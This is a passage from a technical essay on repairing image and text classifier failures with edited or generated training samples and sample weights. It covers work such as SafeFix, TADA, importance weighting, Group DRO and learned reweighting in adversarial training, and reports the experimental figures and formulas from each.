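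SafeFix, Xu and colleagues' system, tries to keep generated images close to real ones by editing photographs from the training set. An image generator receives the outlines of the original photograph and a request for a change, such as red hair. The outlines keep the face and pose roughly the same, and the edited picture keeps the original label. The added pictures therefore have the same label proportions as the photographs they came from, which may differ from the proportions among real red-haired people.

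The image generator in SafeFix sometimes makes mistakes, and in one case it turned the background red instead of the hair. SafeFix therefore uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether each picture shows the requested change and still fits its label. It discards a picture if any answer is no, and about 70–80% of pictures pass.

In the lipstick task, which uses photographs from the CelebA collection, the 1,000 added pictures showed red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. Xu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed to the rise from 90.68% to 91.69% in the accuracy of their ResNet, a common type of image classifier:

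| 1,000 added pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated from text, no filter | 90.93% |
| Generated from text, with filter | 91.15% |
| Edited from photographs, no filter | 91.35% |
| Edited from photographs, with filter | 91.69% |

Editing helped more than filtering. With 5,000 pictures, filtering the edited pictures added only 0.06 points.

Four competing methods of generating images reduced accuracy below that of the unrepaired model in 15 of 72 cases, while SafeFix never did. The tests covered two datasets, three types of classifier and three quantities of added images. The losses were small. The largest was about half a percentage point on 2,600 validation images, or roughly 14 images, and none on CelebA exceeded 0.05 points.

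SafeFix's gain is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues used the same validation set to choose the slices and to score the repair. They give two figures for the original ResNet's accuracy on red-haired people, 89.0% and 90.0%, against 90.7% overall. The validation set has only 621 red-haired people, so the sampling error is about 1.2 points, and chance alone could explain either gap. If part of the gap came from random variation in one training run, it would shrink after any retraining.

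Most of the improvement also came from images outside the targeted slices. After Xu and colleagues added 10,000 pictures, the model classified 8 more red-haired people correctly and about 200 more people overall. In their other task, classifying everyday objects, the repair targeted pink objects and fabric textures and corrected a net 59 predictions. Those two groups can account for at most about 19 of these, since each made up less than 5% of the validation images. The added pictures seem to have worked largely as general augmentation, which helps clean accuracy but is weak evidence that the method repairs specific failures.

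Xu and colleagues compared hair colors using a classifier with CLIP's design. Accuracy fell by 0.81 points after they added images of red-haired people, on whom the classifier hadn't been failing. This suggests that the choice of slice still matters, but the loss was only about 5 of the 621 images, so it could easily be chance.

A filter can confirm that a generated image shows the intended feature, such as red hair, but not that training on it will improve the classifier. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that classifiers recognized generated images more often than matched real ones, which may explain why such images improved the classifiers so little. Developers can check for this problem before retraining by running the old model on the new samples. If it already classifies most of them correctly, the samples probably don't resemble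 its real failures.

### Samples that resemble another class

An alteration can make a correctly labeled image misleading. Random cropping, for example, may cut a photograph of a car down to a single wheel but keep the label "car". A model trained on such crops learns to label pictures of wheels as cars, and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* identifies this overlap between classes as the reason strong cropping lowers accuracy on some ImageNet classes by up to 20 points while raising average accuracy.

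Some of the reported loss is an artifact of the labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many photographs show more than one object. The researchers rescored the models with annotations that list every acceptable label for an image. On the 50 classes that had lost the most, the average drop fell from 5% to 1%. The number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points.

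The remaining losses included real mistakes. In the worst-affected classes, about 53% of confusions were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, and 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. Another 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning, and the other 10% were between unrelated objects, such as bath towels and pillows.

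The obvious remedy is to stop cropping the classes that lose accuracy, but an earlier study had found that this makes matters worse. If the training data contain cropped cars and uncropped wheels, close-ups of wheels will more often have the label "car". The better remedy is to crop cars less. The researchers looked for classes that the model had started to predict wrongly more often, then chose the cropping strength for each that minimized its total mistakes, counting both missed members and false alarms:

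| Cropping | 50 affected classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 53.93% | 76.79% |
| Mild for every class | 59.11% | 74.65% |
| None for classes that lost accuracy | 43.02% | 76.11% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes with more false alarms | 56.34% | 76.68% |

The last policy recovered 2.4 points on the affected classes and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. It relied on validation results from models trained at several cropping strengths, which takes a lot of compute.

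Cropping is general augmentation, but samples edited or generated to target specific failures can overlap with other classes in the same way. If a generator makes a wok look more like a frying pan, adding that picture under the label "wok" may cause the model to misclassify real frying pans. Checking accuracy on woks alone would miss this. Developers need to check which labels the repaired model now predicts too often, then inspect the samples they added for those labels.

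### Targeted samples or broad ones

Samples drawn from the whole range of inputs avoid some of these problems, but much of the training then goes to inputs that the model already handles. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, compared the two approaches with a method called TADA. They trained a classifier briefly, split each class into two clusters by the model's outputs and selected the cluster with the higher average loss. These slowly learned images made up about 30% of CIFAR-10 and often showed small or partly hidden objects.

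TADA adds random noise to each selected image and uses an image generator to remove it, which produces a new version with the same main object but different incidental details. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with ordinary transformations, such as rotations and color changes. Without either, the classifier's test error was 5.07%:

| Added images | From slowly learned images only | From all images |
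|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformations | 4.26% | 4.48% |
| Transformations and generated versions | 3.81% | 4.20% |

Adding less data gave a lower error in both rows. In a related test, augmenting the same number of randomly chosen images worked less well, so the choice of images mattered as well as the number. But slowly learned images come from every class and don't have to share a describable feature, so TADA's success is weaker evidence about a repair that adds hundreds of examples of one kind of sentence.

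Nguyen and colleagues also explain why generating new versions of images can work better than copying the originals. An image contains useful features and incidental details, which they call noise. In their simplified model of training, *k* copies of an image push the classifier *k* times as hard toward the same noise. Generated versions have different noise, so they strengthen only the shared features. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, copying stopped helping once each slowly learned image appeared more than twice, while generated versions kept helping up to a total of five.

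They also show that copies make training steps more variable, but this effect is too small to explain the difference. In their bound on the variance, repetition multiplies the ordinary value by:

1 + [*k*(*k* − 1)*s* / (1 − *s* + *ks*)²] × *B*/*N*

Here *s* is the share of slowly learned images, *B* the number of images per training step and *N* the size of the original dataset. With *s* = 0.3, *k* = 5, *B* = 128 and *N* = 50,000, the factor is about 1.003, so the repeated noise is the more plausible cause.

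The new versions also have to stay close to the originals. When Nguyen and colleagues started the generator from pure noise instead of real images, the classifier did worse than with no added images. Removing too little noise produced near copies of the originals, and starting with too much noise produced poor images.

Broad samples did better in an experiment from *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026). A classifier had to identify which of three simple shapes appeared in images that also varied in size, orientation and position. Sarkar planted two faults in the 30,000 training images. Each shape appeared only at certain horizontal positions, so position revealed the shape, and the images covered only the first five of 40 orientations.

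To diagnose the faults, Sarkar measured how much the model's loss depended on each factor:

*F* = variation in loss between settings of the factor / variation within settings

Orientation had an *F* of 45.9 and horizontal position 2.1, both statistically significant. A significant *F* doesn't show what kind of fault the model has, so Sarkar also checked accuracy on settings missing from the training data. This showed that the model needed training images with more orientations. For position, which the training data already covered, the model needed pairs of images that differed only in position.

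Sarkar then fine-tuned the classifier on 3,000 images, either targeted at the two faults or drawn from a balanced collection:

| Added images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted | 79.0% |
| Targeted, with a penalty for reacting to position | 75.1% |
| Random, from the balanced collection | 82.4% |
| Domain randomization, from the balanced collection | 85.1% |

The diagnosis led to useful samples, but an equally large broad sample may work better when developers can sample from the same mix of inputs that the model will face. The broad samples came from the same balanced collection as the test images, so they corrected both faults at once in the right proportions. But the targeted images with new orientations kept the other factors as they were in the biased training data, including the link between shape and position.

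This comparison doesn't show that targeting is worse in general. The broad samples came from a better source, and a fair test would draw the targeted samples from it too. The model's weakness was also unusually common, since about seven-eighths of the balanced images had orientations it had never seen. If a failure slice made up 2% of inputs, 3,000 random samples would contain only about 60 examples of it. Chance may also have played a part, since the two broad sets came from the same collection but differed by 2.7 points. Because Sarkar tested only on balanced images, the results don't show whether any repair hurt accuracy on data like the original training set.

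The penalty in the third row was meant to stop the model from using position, but it lowered accuracy. In a second task, the same kind of penalty made the model less sensitive to complex backgrounds, but *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the model replaced one shortcut with another. That may overstate the harm, because *F* is a ratio and can be large even when the remaining errors are tiny. The model's score on this task rose from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect.

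### How many samples to add

More generated data can raise or lower accuracy. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, found both effects when they trained four types of classifier on six image datasets with up to eight generated images for every real one. Their theory weighs the benefit of a larger training set against the difference between generated and real data. If there are α generated images per real image, then for any classifier:

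|error on the training mix − error on real data| ≤ *d* × α/(1 + α)

Both errors are averages over unlimited data, not errors on the training images. The distance *d* is the largest difference between any event's probability under the real data and its probability under the generated data. With *d* = 0.1 and equal amounts of real and generated data, the two errors can differ by up to 5 percentage points.

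A targeted repair makes *d* large even if every sample is perfectly realistic. When all the added samples come from a slice that makes up 2% of ordinary inputs, *d* is at least 0.98. Adding 200 such samples to 10,000 ordinary ones keeps the two errors within about 2 points of each other, but if half of the training data comes from the slice, they can differ by 49 points. This is a worst case, and Ribeiro and Lundberg lost only about a point with equal parts of old and new data. Still, accuracy on a heavily targeted training mix is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

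Kua and Song also show that generated data can't improve a classifier by more than the gap between its current error and the lowest error its design allows. This fits their finding that the most accurate type of classifier gained the least on the two CIFAR datasets. Ordinary transformations of real images achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps, so they are worth trying before a generator.

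The best amount of added data varies between tasks. Xu and colleagues' ResNet did almost equally well with 1,000 added pictures (91.69%) and 10,000 (91.71%). *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) reports that in medical tasks, adding 45% generated data usually left performance stable, while adding 91% typically lowered it.

The amount of real data matters too. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes disease classifiers trained on 40,000 generated images, balanced across demographic groups, and varying numbers of real ones. With only 500 real images, adding the generated ones hurt performance. With about 20,000, the classifier matched the average score of one trained on all 58,499 real images. With 40,000, it also matched that average and raised the worst-served group's score from 0.17 to 0.31, on a scale where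 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

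## What sample weights can and cannot correct

Developers who have collected 2,000 targeted samples don't have to choose between using them at full strength and throwing some away. They can give each sample a weight, which multiplies its loss during training. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of example *i* and there are *n* examples, the training loss becomes:

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (−log *f*(*y*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ))

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. Upweighting failures strengthens a repair because errors on those examples then add more to the training loss. The added samples can also be downweighted to limit the repair and protect predictions on other inputs.

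In *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) make several altered versions of each training example and weight each version in proportion to e^(loss/λ), where λ controls how much the weights differ. With λ = 1, a version whose correct label the classifier gives a probability of 0.06 counts about 16 times as much as one whose correct label it gives 0.94.

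### The slice's share of the loss

Downweighting is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 original reviews belong to the failure slice and developers add 2,000 more, each with weight *w*. The slice's share of the total weight is then:

(200 + 2,000*w*) / (10,000 + 2,000*w*)

At *w* = 1 the slice makes up 18.3% of the loss, up from 2%. A weight of 0.158 holds it at 5%.

These figures hold only if the average loss is the same inside and outside the slice, which isn't true when a repair begins. If the old model has a loss of 2.8 on each added failure and an average of 0.28 on the original reviews, the added samples initially account for about 24% of the total loss, even at a weight of 0.158. Their share falls as the model learns them.

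Counting each new sample as less than a sixth of an original one may look like a waste of the work of collecting it. But the new samples still tell the model more about the slice than the original 200 could. Kish's effective sample size, which *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) uses to measure the cost of unequal weights, is:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

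For the slice, this is (200 + 316)² / (200 + 50), or about 1,065. Other ways of weighting the same reviews give different results:

| Slice reviews used | Slice's share of total weight | Effective sample size of slice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 originals at weight 1 | 2% | 200 |
| 200 originals at weight 2.58 | 5% | 200 |
| 200 originals at weight 1, 2,000 added at 0.158 | 5% | 1,065 |
| All 2,200 at weight 0.234 | 5% | 2,200 |
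| All 2,200 at weight 1 | 18.3% | 2,200 |

Upweighting the originals gives the slice the same 5% share as adding and downweighting, but the model still trains on only 200 reviews, with all their accidental features. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, so going from 200 to 1,065 cuts it by more than half. Weighting a few examples too heavily can also hurt accuracy. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) describes cases in which upweighting made accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group collapse as training went on, and attributes this to overfitting a small group.

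The fourth row has the largest effective sample size for a 5% share because all the slice's weights are equal. Developers might still prefer the third row if they trust the original reviews more than the generated ones. The formula treats every sample as independent, so the table's figure would be much too high if the 2,000 samples were variations on a few sentences.

### Weights compared with copies

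Giving a sample a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times when every training step uses the whole dataset. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for models that learn from several sources of data. But most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. A large weight on a rare sample then causes occasional large steps, while copies of the sample cause frequent small ones, so weighting makes the steps more variable even though their average is the same.

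An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, work out the difference for two groups. Let *a* be the share of the loss that a group should have, *f* its share of the samples, and *g* the size of the gradient from one of its samples. The average squared gradient is:

- with resampling: *a*₁*g*₁² + *a*₂*g*₂²
- with weights: (*a*₁²/*f*₁)*g*₁² + (*a*₂²/*f*₂)*g*₂²

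Suppose the original 200 reviews, 2% of the data, are upweighted until they make up half of the loss. If all gradients have size 1 before weighting, their mean squared size is about 12.8 with weights and 1 with resampling. Downweighting raises this figure much less. It is 1.12 when all 2,200 slice reviews share one weight and make up 5% of the loss. In that case, weights give steadier steps than resampling if the slice's gradients are more than about twice as large as the others, which is plausible for failures.

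An and colleagues also show that a large weight can push training out of a good minimum. Their toy loss has two minima, and the better one depends on a group that should contribute 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the samples. Each sample from that group therefore gets a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, every step on such a sample overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. Training that started near the better minimum ended up in the worse one. When they drew samples from that group 60% of the time, with no weights, training stayed near the better minimum.

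Li and colleagues saw the same difference in a real model that translated English into Czech (56 million sentence pairs) and Romanian (600,000). Gradient size varied more between batches with weights (variance 2.25) than with resampling (0.62). The model learned Romanian faster with resampling but was more prone to overfitting the Romanian data. With enough training, it reached the same validation loss with both methods.

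### Importance weights

Developers can also calculate weights from the mix of inputs that they expect. As before, let *q*(*x*) be the frequency of review *x* in training, and let *t*(*x*) be its frequency where the model will be used. The importance weight of a review is *t*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so the average weighted loss is:

Σₓ *q*(*x*) × [*t*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × loss(*x*) = Σₓ *t*(*x*) × loss(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average loss on the reviews the model will classify once deployed. In the example, slice reviews get a weight of 0.02/0.183, or 0.109, and all others get 0.98/0.817, or 1.2. The 2,200 slice reviews then count as 240 out of 12,000, the original 2%, though the model still trains on all of them. If the model will be deployed on a site where a fifth of reviews contain indirect negation, the weights are 1.09 and 0.98, so close to 1 that developers could leave them out.

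Importance weights restore only the proportions used to compute them. In the earlier example, the added reviews made positive labels 26 times as common as negative ones within the slice. A single weight for the whole slice would leave that ratio unchanged. Giving each positive review 1/26 of the weight of each negative one restores even odds during training, whereas the log-odds correction adjusts the finished model.

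How much sample weights change a model depends on whether it can fit all the training examples at once. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to points that follow a curve. The line cannot pass through all the points, so the weights determine which ones it misses.

### Models that fit every training point

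Large networks often fit all their training data, and sample weights may then make no difference to the final model. For a linear model with squared error, the weighted loss is a sum of terms *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · θ − *y*ᵢ)². If the weights are positive, this sum is zero exactly when the model fits every sample, so changing the weights doesn't change which solutions fit the data perfectly.

When more than one solution fits every training sample, the weights also don't change which one training finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for linear models with more parameters than samples, as long as no sample's features are a linear combination of the others'. Whatever the weights, each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one solution reachable this way from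 a given starting point fits every sample. If training starts from zero, that is the minimum-norm solution.

The earlier example in which one correct added sample raised the error on ordinary inputs from 1 to 2.25 shows what this means for a repair. Suppose that both parameters start at 0 and each training step moves them by 0.1 × the sample's weight × the remaining error on that sample:

| Sample weight | Parameters after 10 steps | Error on ordinary inputs | Parameters after 200 steps | Error on ordinary inputs |
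|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.158 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.24 |

After 10 steps, training on the downweighted sample has made the model slightly better on ordinary inputs, but after 200 steps it has hurt the model almost as much as training on a sample at full weight. Downweighting merely slowed the learning, so it protected the model only because training stopped early.

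L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, can make sample weights matter even after long training. With a penalty of (μ/2) × (sum of squared parameters), both parameters in this example settle at *w*/(2*w* + μ). When μ = 0.01, a weak penalty, each parameter is 0.50 at full weight and 0.48 at a weight of 0.158, so the weight hardly matters. When μ = 1, each is 0.33 at full weight and 0.12 at the lower weight, but the model's output for the added sample is then 0.67 or 0.24 when it should be 1. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks, where regularization makes weights matter only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

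Classifiers need a slightly different argument, because −log of a probability never quite reaches zero. Let *m* be the log-odds that a two-label model gives to the correct label. When *m* is large, the loss is about e^(−*m*), and a weight of *w* turns this into:

*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − log *w*))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering *m* by 2.3, which matters a lot when *m* is around 3 and very little when it is around 100. If a linear model can separate the labels perfectly, training keeps raising *m* without limit, and the boundary between the labels approaches the one with the widest gap to the nearest samples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that weights can't move this boundary because giving a point a weight of 10 is equivalent to including it ten times, which doesn't change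 where the points are.

### When weights still matter

Byrd and Lipton found the effect in real networks before there was a full theory of it. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the models labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is raised by comparing majority votes of nine models each, but it would be hard to explain if the weights still had a large effect.

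The effect of sample weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so most repairs by fine-tuning probably end while the weights still affect predictions. A weight chosen for a short run may also be wrong for a longer one, so developers should choose the weight and the stopping point together.

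In the same experiments, L2 regularization preserved some of the sample weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute this difference to L2 keeping the parameters from growing without limit, which dropout does not do. Removing examples of one animal, unlike downweighting them, had a lasting effect on predictions.

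Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) supplied a theory for these observations in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang and colleagues then traced the problem to the shape of the loss and replaced its exponential tail with one that falls like 1/*m*^α. With α = 1, a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing *m* by 10, and this effect doesn't fade as *m* grows. The weights also affected neural networks that fit all their training data, although the theory covers only linear models.

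The right weights for the new loss may be much larger than the usual importance weights. In Wang and colleagues' theoretical example, one label is τ times as common as the other in training, but both labels are equally common in use. The importance weight for the rare label would be τ, but the weight that works is about τ³, or 1,000 for a ratio of 10 to 1, because a sample's influence on the final boundary grows only with the cube root of its weight. The example assumes far more features than samples, so the cube is not a general rule.

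Zhai and colleagues extended the negative result to weights that change during training, as in methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. As long as the weights settle at positive values, the linear model ends up the same. The result depends on the training samples and the starting point. Adding more varied samples can therefore help when changing the weights can't, but a harmful sample can also do its full damage at a low weight. Their neural network results assume very wide networks and long training, so they describe that limit better than they describe a typical repair.

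The most recent theory is consistent with this. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) studies networks that choose treatments and are trained with each patient's outcome as a weight. With very long training, a very wide network with one hidden layer approaches the simplest function that separates the data, by a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the weights. This result assumes that the network's predictions settle into a stable pattern.

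Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what weights do before that limit. They trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the common distinctions are learned faster because they account for more of the variation in the labels. Weights can even out these speeds but don't change the final outputs.

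Weights also have a lasting effect when the part of the model in training is too small to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which only the last layer is retrained. They looked for the weight on a rare label that gives both labels the same error rate. If π is the rare label's share of the samples, *r* = (1 − π)/π is the ratio of common to rare, and δ is the number of features per sample, the answer for squared error and idealized data is:

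*r* + (*r* − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

When a rare label makes up 20% of samples and there is one feature for every five samples, the formula gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. No weight can equalize the error rates once δ, the number of features per sample, reaches 2π, twice the rare label's share. For a label with a 2% share, equalizing them therefore takes more than 25 samples per feature. The formula aims for equal error rates rather than high overall accuracy, so it suits developers who care more about the rare label than about clean accuracy.

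### What weights cannot supply

Sample weights change how much each sample influences training, but they can't correct a wrong label. Suppose that 10% of the 2,000 added reviews are mislabeled and all the originals are correct. At full weight, the mislabeled reviews account for 9.1% of the slice's total weight. Reducing the weight of every added review to 0.158 only lowers that share to 6.1%, and it also reduces the influence of the correctly labeled additions. Only removing or relabeling the mislabeled reviews eliminates the errors.

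Upweighting the samples with the highest loss can worsen the effect of wrong labels, because a good model will have a high loss on them. Yi and colleagues note that changing one word in a sentence can change its label, as when replacing "She" with "He" in "She is my daughter" makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable. One version of their method avoids relying on the old label by training the model to give the altered sentence the same probabilities as the original, but they warn that this can mislead the model when its prediction for the original is wrong.

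Weights also cannot make up for missing counterexamples. Importance weighting requires training data that includes every kind of input the model will receive, since no weight can increase the influence of an absent sample. In the two-parameter example, even the best combination of weight and stopping point leaves an error of 0.89 on ordinary inputs. Adding the counterexample described earlier removes this error.

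Whether weights are worth trying therefore depends on why the repair lowered accuracy:

| Cause of the loss | Can weights correct it? |
|---|---|
| Changed proportions of labels or phrases | Yes, if the weights distinguish the affected groups and the model doesn't fit all its training data exactly |
| Too many of the model's own mistakes among similar inputs | Yes, if the data also include the cases it got right and developers know how they selected the mistakes |
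| A model too simple to fit both the slice and other inputs | Partly: weights determine where it makes errors but can't remove the conflict |
| Too few different samples from the slice | No, but developers can add more samples and downweight them to limit the change in proportions |
| A shortcut that fits all the added samples | No: downweighting weakens the shortcut and the repair together, and the model needs counterexamples |
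| Wrong or ambiguous labels | No, apart from a weight of zero for samples known to be bad |
| Generated samples that look unrealistic or resemble another class | Partly: downweighting limits their influence, but better samples are needed |
| Forgetting during fine-tuning | Partly, if training includes original data; with new samples alone, one weight for all of them only changes the effective learning rate |

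## Experiments on reweighting

Weights are easy to change, but published repairs usually change them together with the data or the training procedure, which makes their effect hard to isolate. In the language-inference repair by He and colleagues, for example, they used two original examples for every new one because repairing some of the ten clusters of errors interfered with others. For sentiment, where they combined only two clusters, they used equal numbers of original and new examples.

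The language-inference repair did not visibly reduce overall accuracy, but He and colleagues don't report a run with equal parts on the same clusters. The extra original data may have prevented a loss, or it may have weakened a repair that would have been harmless anyway.

### Worst-group training

He and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no new samples. It uses Group DRO, a method from 2019 whose full name is group distributionally robust optimization. Group DRO trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst group:

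minimize over θ: the largest, over all groups *g*, of (average loss on group *g*)

Training keeps shifting weight toward whichever group currently has the highest average loss, so developers have to know each example's group. Just Train Twice (2021) avoids this requirement by training one model on all the data, then a second with more weight on the examples that had a high loss under the first model.

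According to He and colleagues, methods that change the training objective usually improve accuracy on difficult groups but reduce it on other groups or overall. In their own test, Group DRO didn't even deliver the improvement:

| | Before repair | Group DRO | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, average of clusters | 81.45% | 80.37% | 83.00% |
| Sentiment, overall | 93.77% | 93.49% | 94.32% |
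| Language inference, average of clusters | 60.57% | 58.57% | 64.85% |
| Language inference, overall | 93.46% | 93.46% | 93.62% |

These losses are smaller than they look, and Group DRO probably had very little effect here in either direction. The overall drop on sentiment is about one review out of 436. On language inference, five of the ten clusters didn't change at all, and the average fell only because accuracy on one cluster dropped from 53.85% to 30.77%, which matches a change from 7 to 4 correct answers out of 13. Average accuracy on the other nine clusters rose by about 0.3 points.

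In another sentiment test, He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the clusters' existing examples mixed with random training data, without any generated sentences. Accuracy fell from 81.74% to 78.70% on one cluster and rose from 81.13% to 82.20% on the other. Group DRO gave nearly the same results, 78.70% and 82.03%. They attribute the fall to overfitting. Giving a few examples more influence didn't teach the model much about the rest of the cluster. Adding generated sentences raised accuracy on both clusters.

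Weighting by loss has had better results when it doesn't change the balance between examples. Yi and colleagues report that giving more weight to the harder altered versions of a training example improved accuracy on language and image tasks. Their weights add up to 1 within each original example, so extra weight on one altered version comes from the other versions of the same example. This keeps a failure slice from taking weight from ordinary data, but it also means the scheme can't strengthen a repair by giving that slice more weight.

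### Weighting failures by their consequences

Developers may accept lower overall accuracy if the failures they prevent are serious enough. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained classifiers to predict whether a simulated robot would run into trouble in the next five seconds. Straying more than 3 meters from the direct path had a cost of 1, coming within 0.8 meters of an obstacle a cost of 5, and a collision a cost of 25. An example with cost *c* received a weight of:

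*w* = 1 + λ*c*

With λ = 2, a near-miss counts 11 times as much as a normal moment, and a path deviation 3 times as much. The 2,000 simulated runs contained no collisions, so near-misses were the most serious failures in the main experiment. A logistic regression model gave these results:

| Method | Near-misses predicted | Normal moments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that only balance failures and normal moments | 85.1% | 14.3% |
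| Standard model with a lower threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| Weights based on severity | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Weights based on severity, speed, distance and sensor noise | 99.8% | 49.9% |

Weighting by severity cut the share of missed near-misses from 14.9% to 1.5% but more than doubled the false alarms. These rates imply that overall accuracy fell from about 87% to 80% on the test data, where 57% of examples were normal. Ferzana had discarded most of the normal examples beforehand. If normal examples had kept their original share of 92%, accuracy would have fallen from about 86% to 69%.

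Ferzana also varied the weight λ alone. As λ increased from 0 to 4, the share of near-misses predicted rose from 82.3% to 99.5%, but the F1 score fell from 0.851 to 0.780. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In this simple model, adjusting the weight traded false alarms against missed failures.

Lowering the decision threshold also catches more near-misses but raises more false alarms, and it needs no retraining. Ferzana tried a lower threshold, but at a false-alarm rate of 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for weighting, so the results don't show whether weighting is better. The only comparison at equal false-alarm rates was between the two severity-based weighting schemes. The simpler weights caught 98.4% of near-misses and the more elaborate ones 98.6%, so most of the elaborate weights' apparent advantage came from raising more alarms.

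Weighting had much less effect on more flexible models. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, caught 99.8% of near-misses without weighting. Weighting raised this to 100.0% after rounding and lowered the F1 score from 0.991 to 0.987.

A second simulation used a less cautious controller, and 108 of its 600 runs ended in a collision. Severity weights raised the share of collisions predicted from 85.0% to 96.6%, but false alarms also rose from 23.5% to 41.3%. With the more elaborate weights, the classifier predicted 98.4% of collisions but flagged 79.9% of normal moments. Ferzana considers the simpler weights more practical for most robots.

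Weighting did not visibly hurt performance on sensor data from a real robot following a wall. With weighting, logistic regression predicted 100% of the robot's upcoming sharp turns, up from 67.9%, and the F1 score rose from 0.787 to 0.815. But these turns were successful maneuvers used as a proxy for failures. The examples also came from overlapping stretches of one continuous run, so training and test examples may have shared some readings.

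### Learned weights in adversarial training

Researchers have studied weights most closely in adversarial training, where an algorithm can generate a failure from almost any image. This makes it easy to measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on perturbed test images. A common limit on the perturbation is 8/255, meaning no color value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

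Without any weighting, targeted augmentation can greatly reduce general accuracy. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on perturbed images. The error rate fell from 94.06% to 70.32% on perturbed images but rose from 20.87% to 32.18% on clean ones. They then changed the labels instead of the weights, creating extra labels for the alterations and moving 3% of an altered image's label to one of them. This lowered the clean error rate to 26.70%, reversing about half of the increase, and the error rate on perturbed images to 32.70%.

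Earlier weighting schemes mostly used a fixed formula that favored images near the boundary between two labels. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small second network to choose the weights. For each image, this network receives the differences between the classifier's probability for the correct label and its probability for every other label. Training repeats three steps:

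1. The classifier takes a trial step with the current weights.
2. The weighting network adjusts so that the trial step would have worked better on perturbed held-out images. It gives more weight to training images that push the classifier in the same direction as the held-out ones, and less to those that push the other way.
3. The classifier takes its real step with the new weights.

On CIFAR-10, with a large network and perturbations of up to 8/255, the results were:

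| Weights | Clean | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Formula (GAIRAT) | 84.7% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
| Formula (MAIL) | 83.2% | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| Learned | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |

PGD and AutoAttack both search for harmful perturbations, but AutoAttack is more thorough. GAIRAT's weights seemed to improve robustness by 4.8 points under PGD, but under AutoAttack they reduced it by 4.6 points. MAIL gained 4 points of robustness under AutoAttack and lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy. On a smaller network, it gained 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.3 points under AutoAttack, so a weighting formula that suits one model may be wrong for another.

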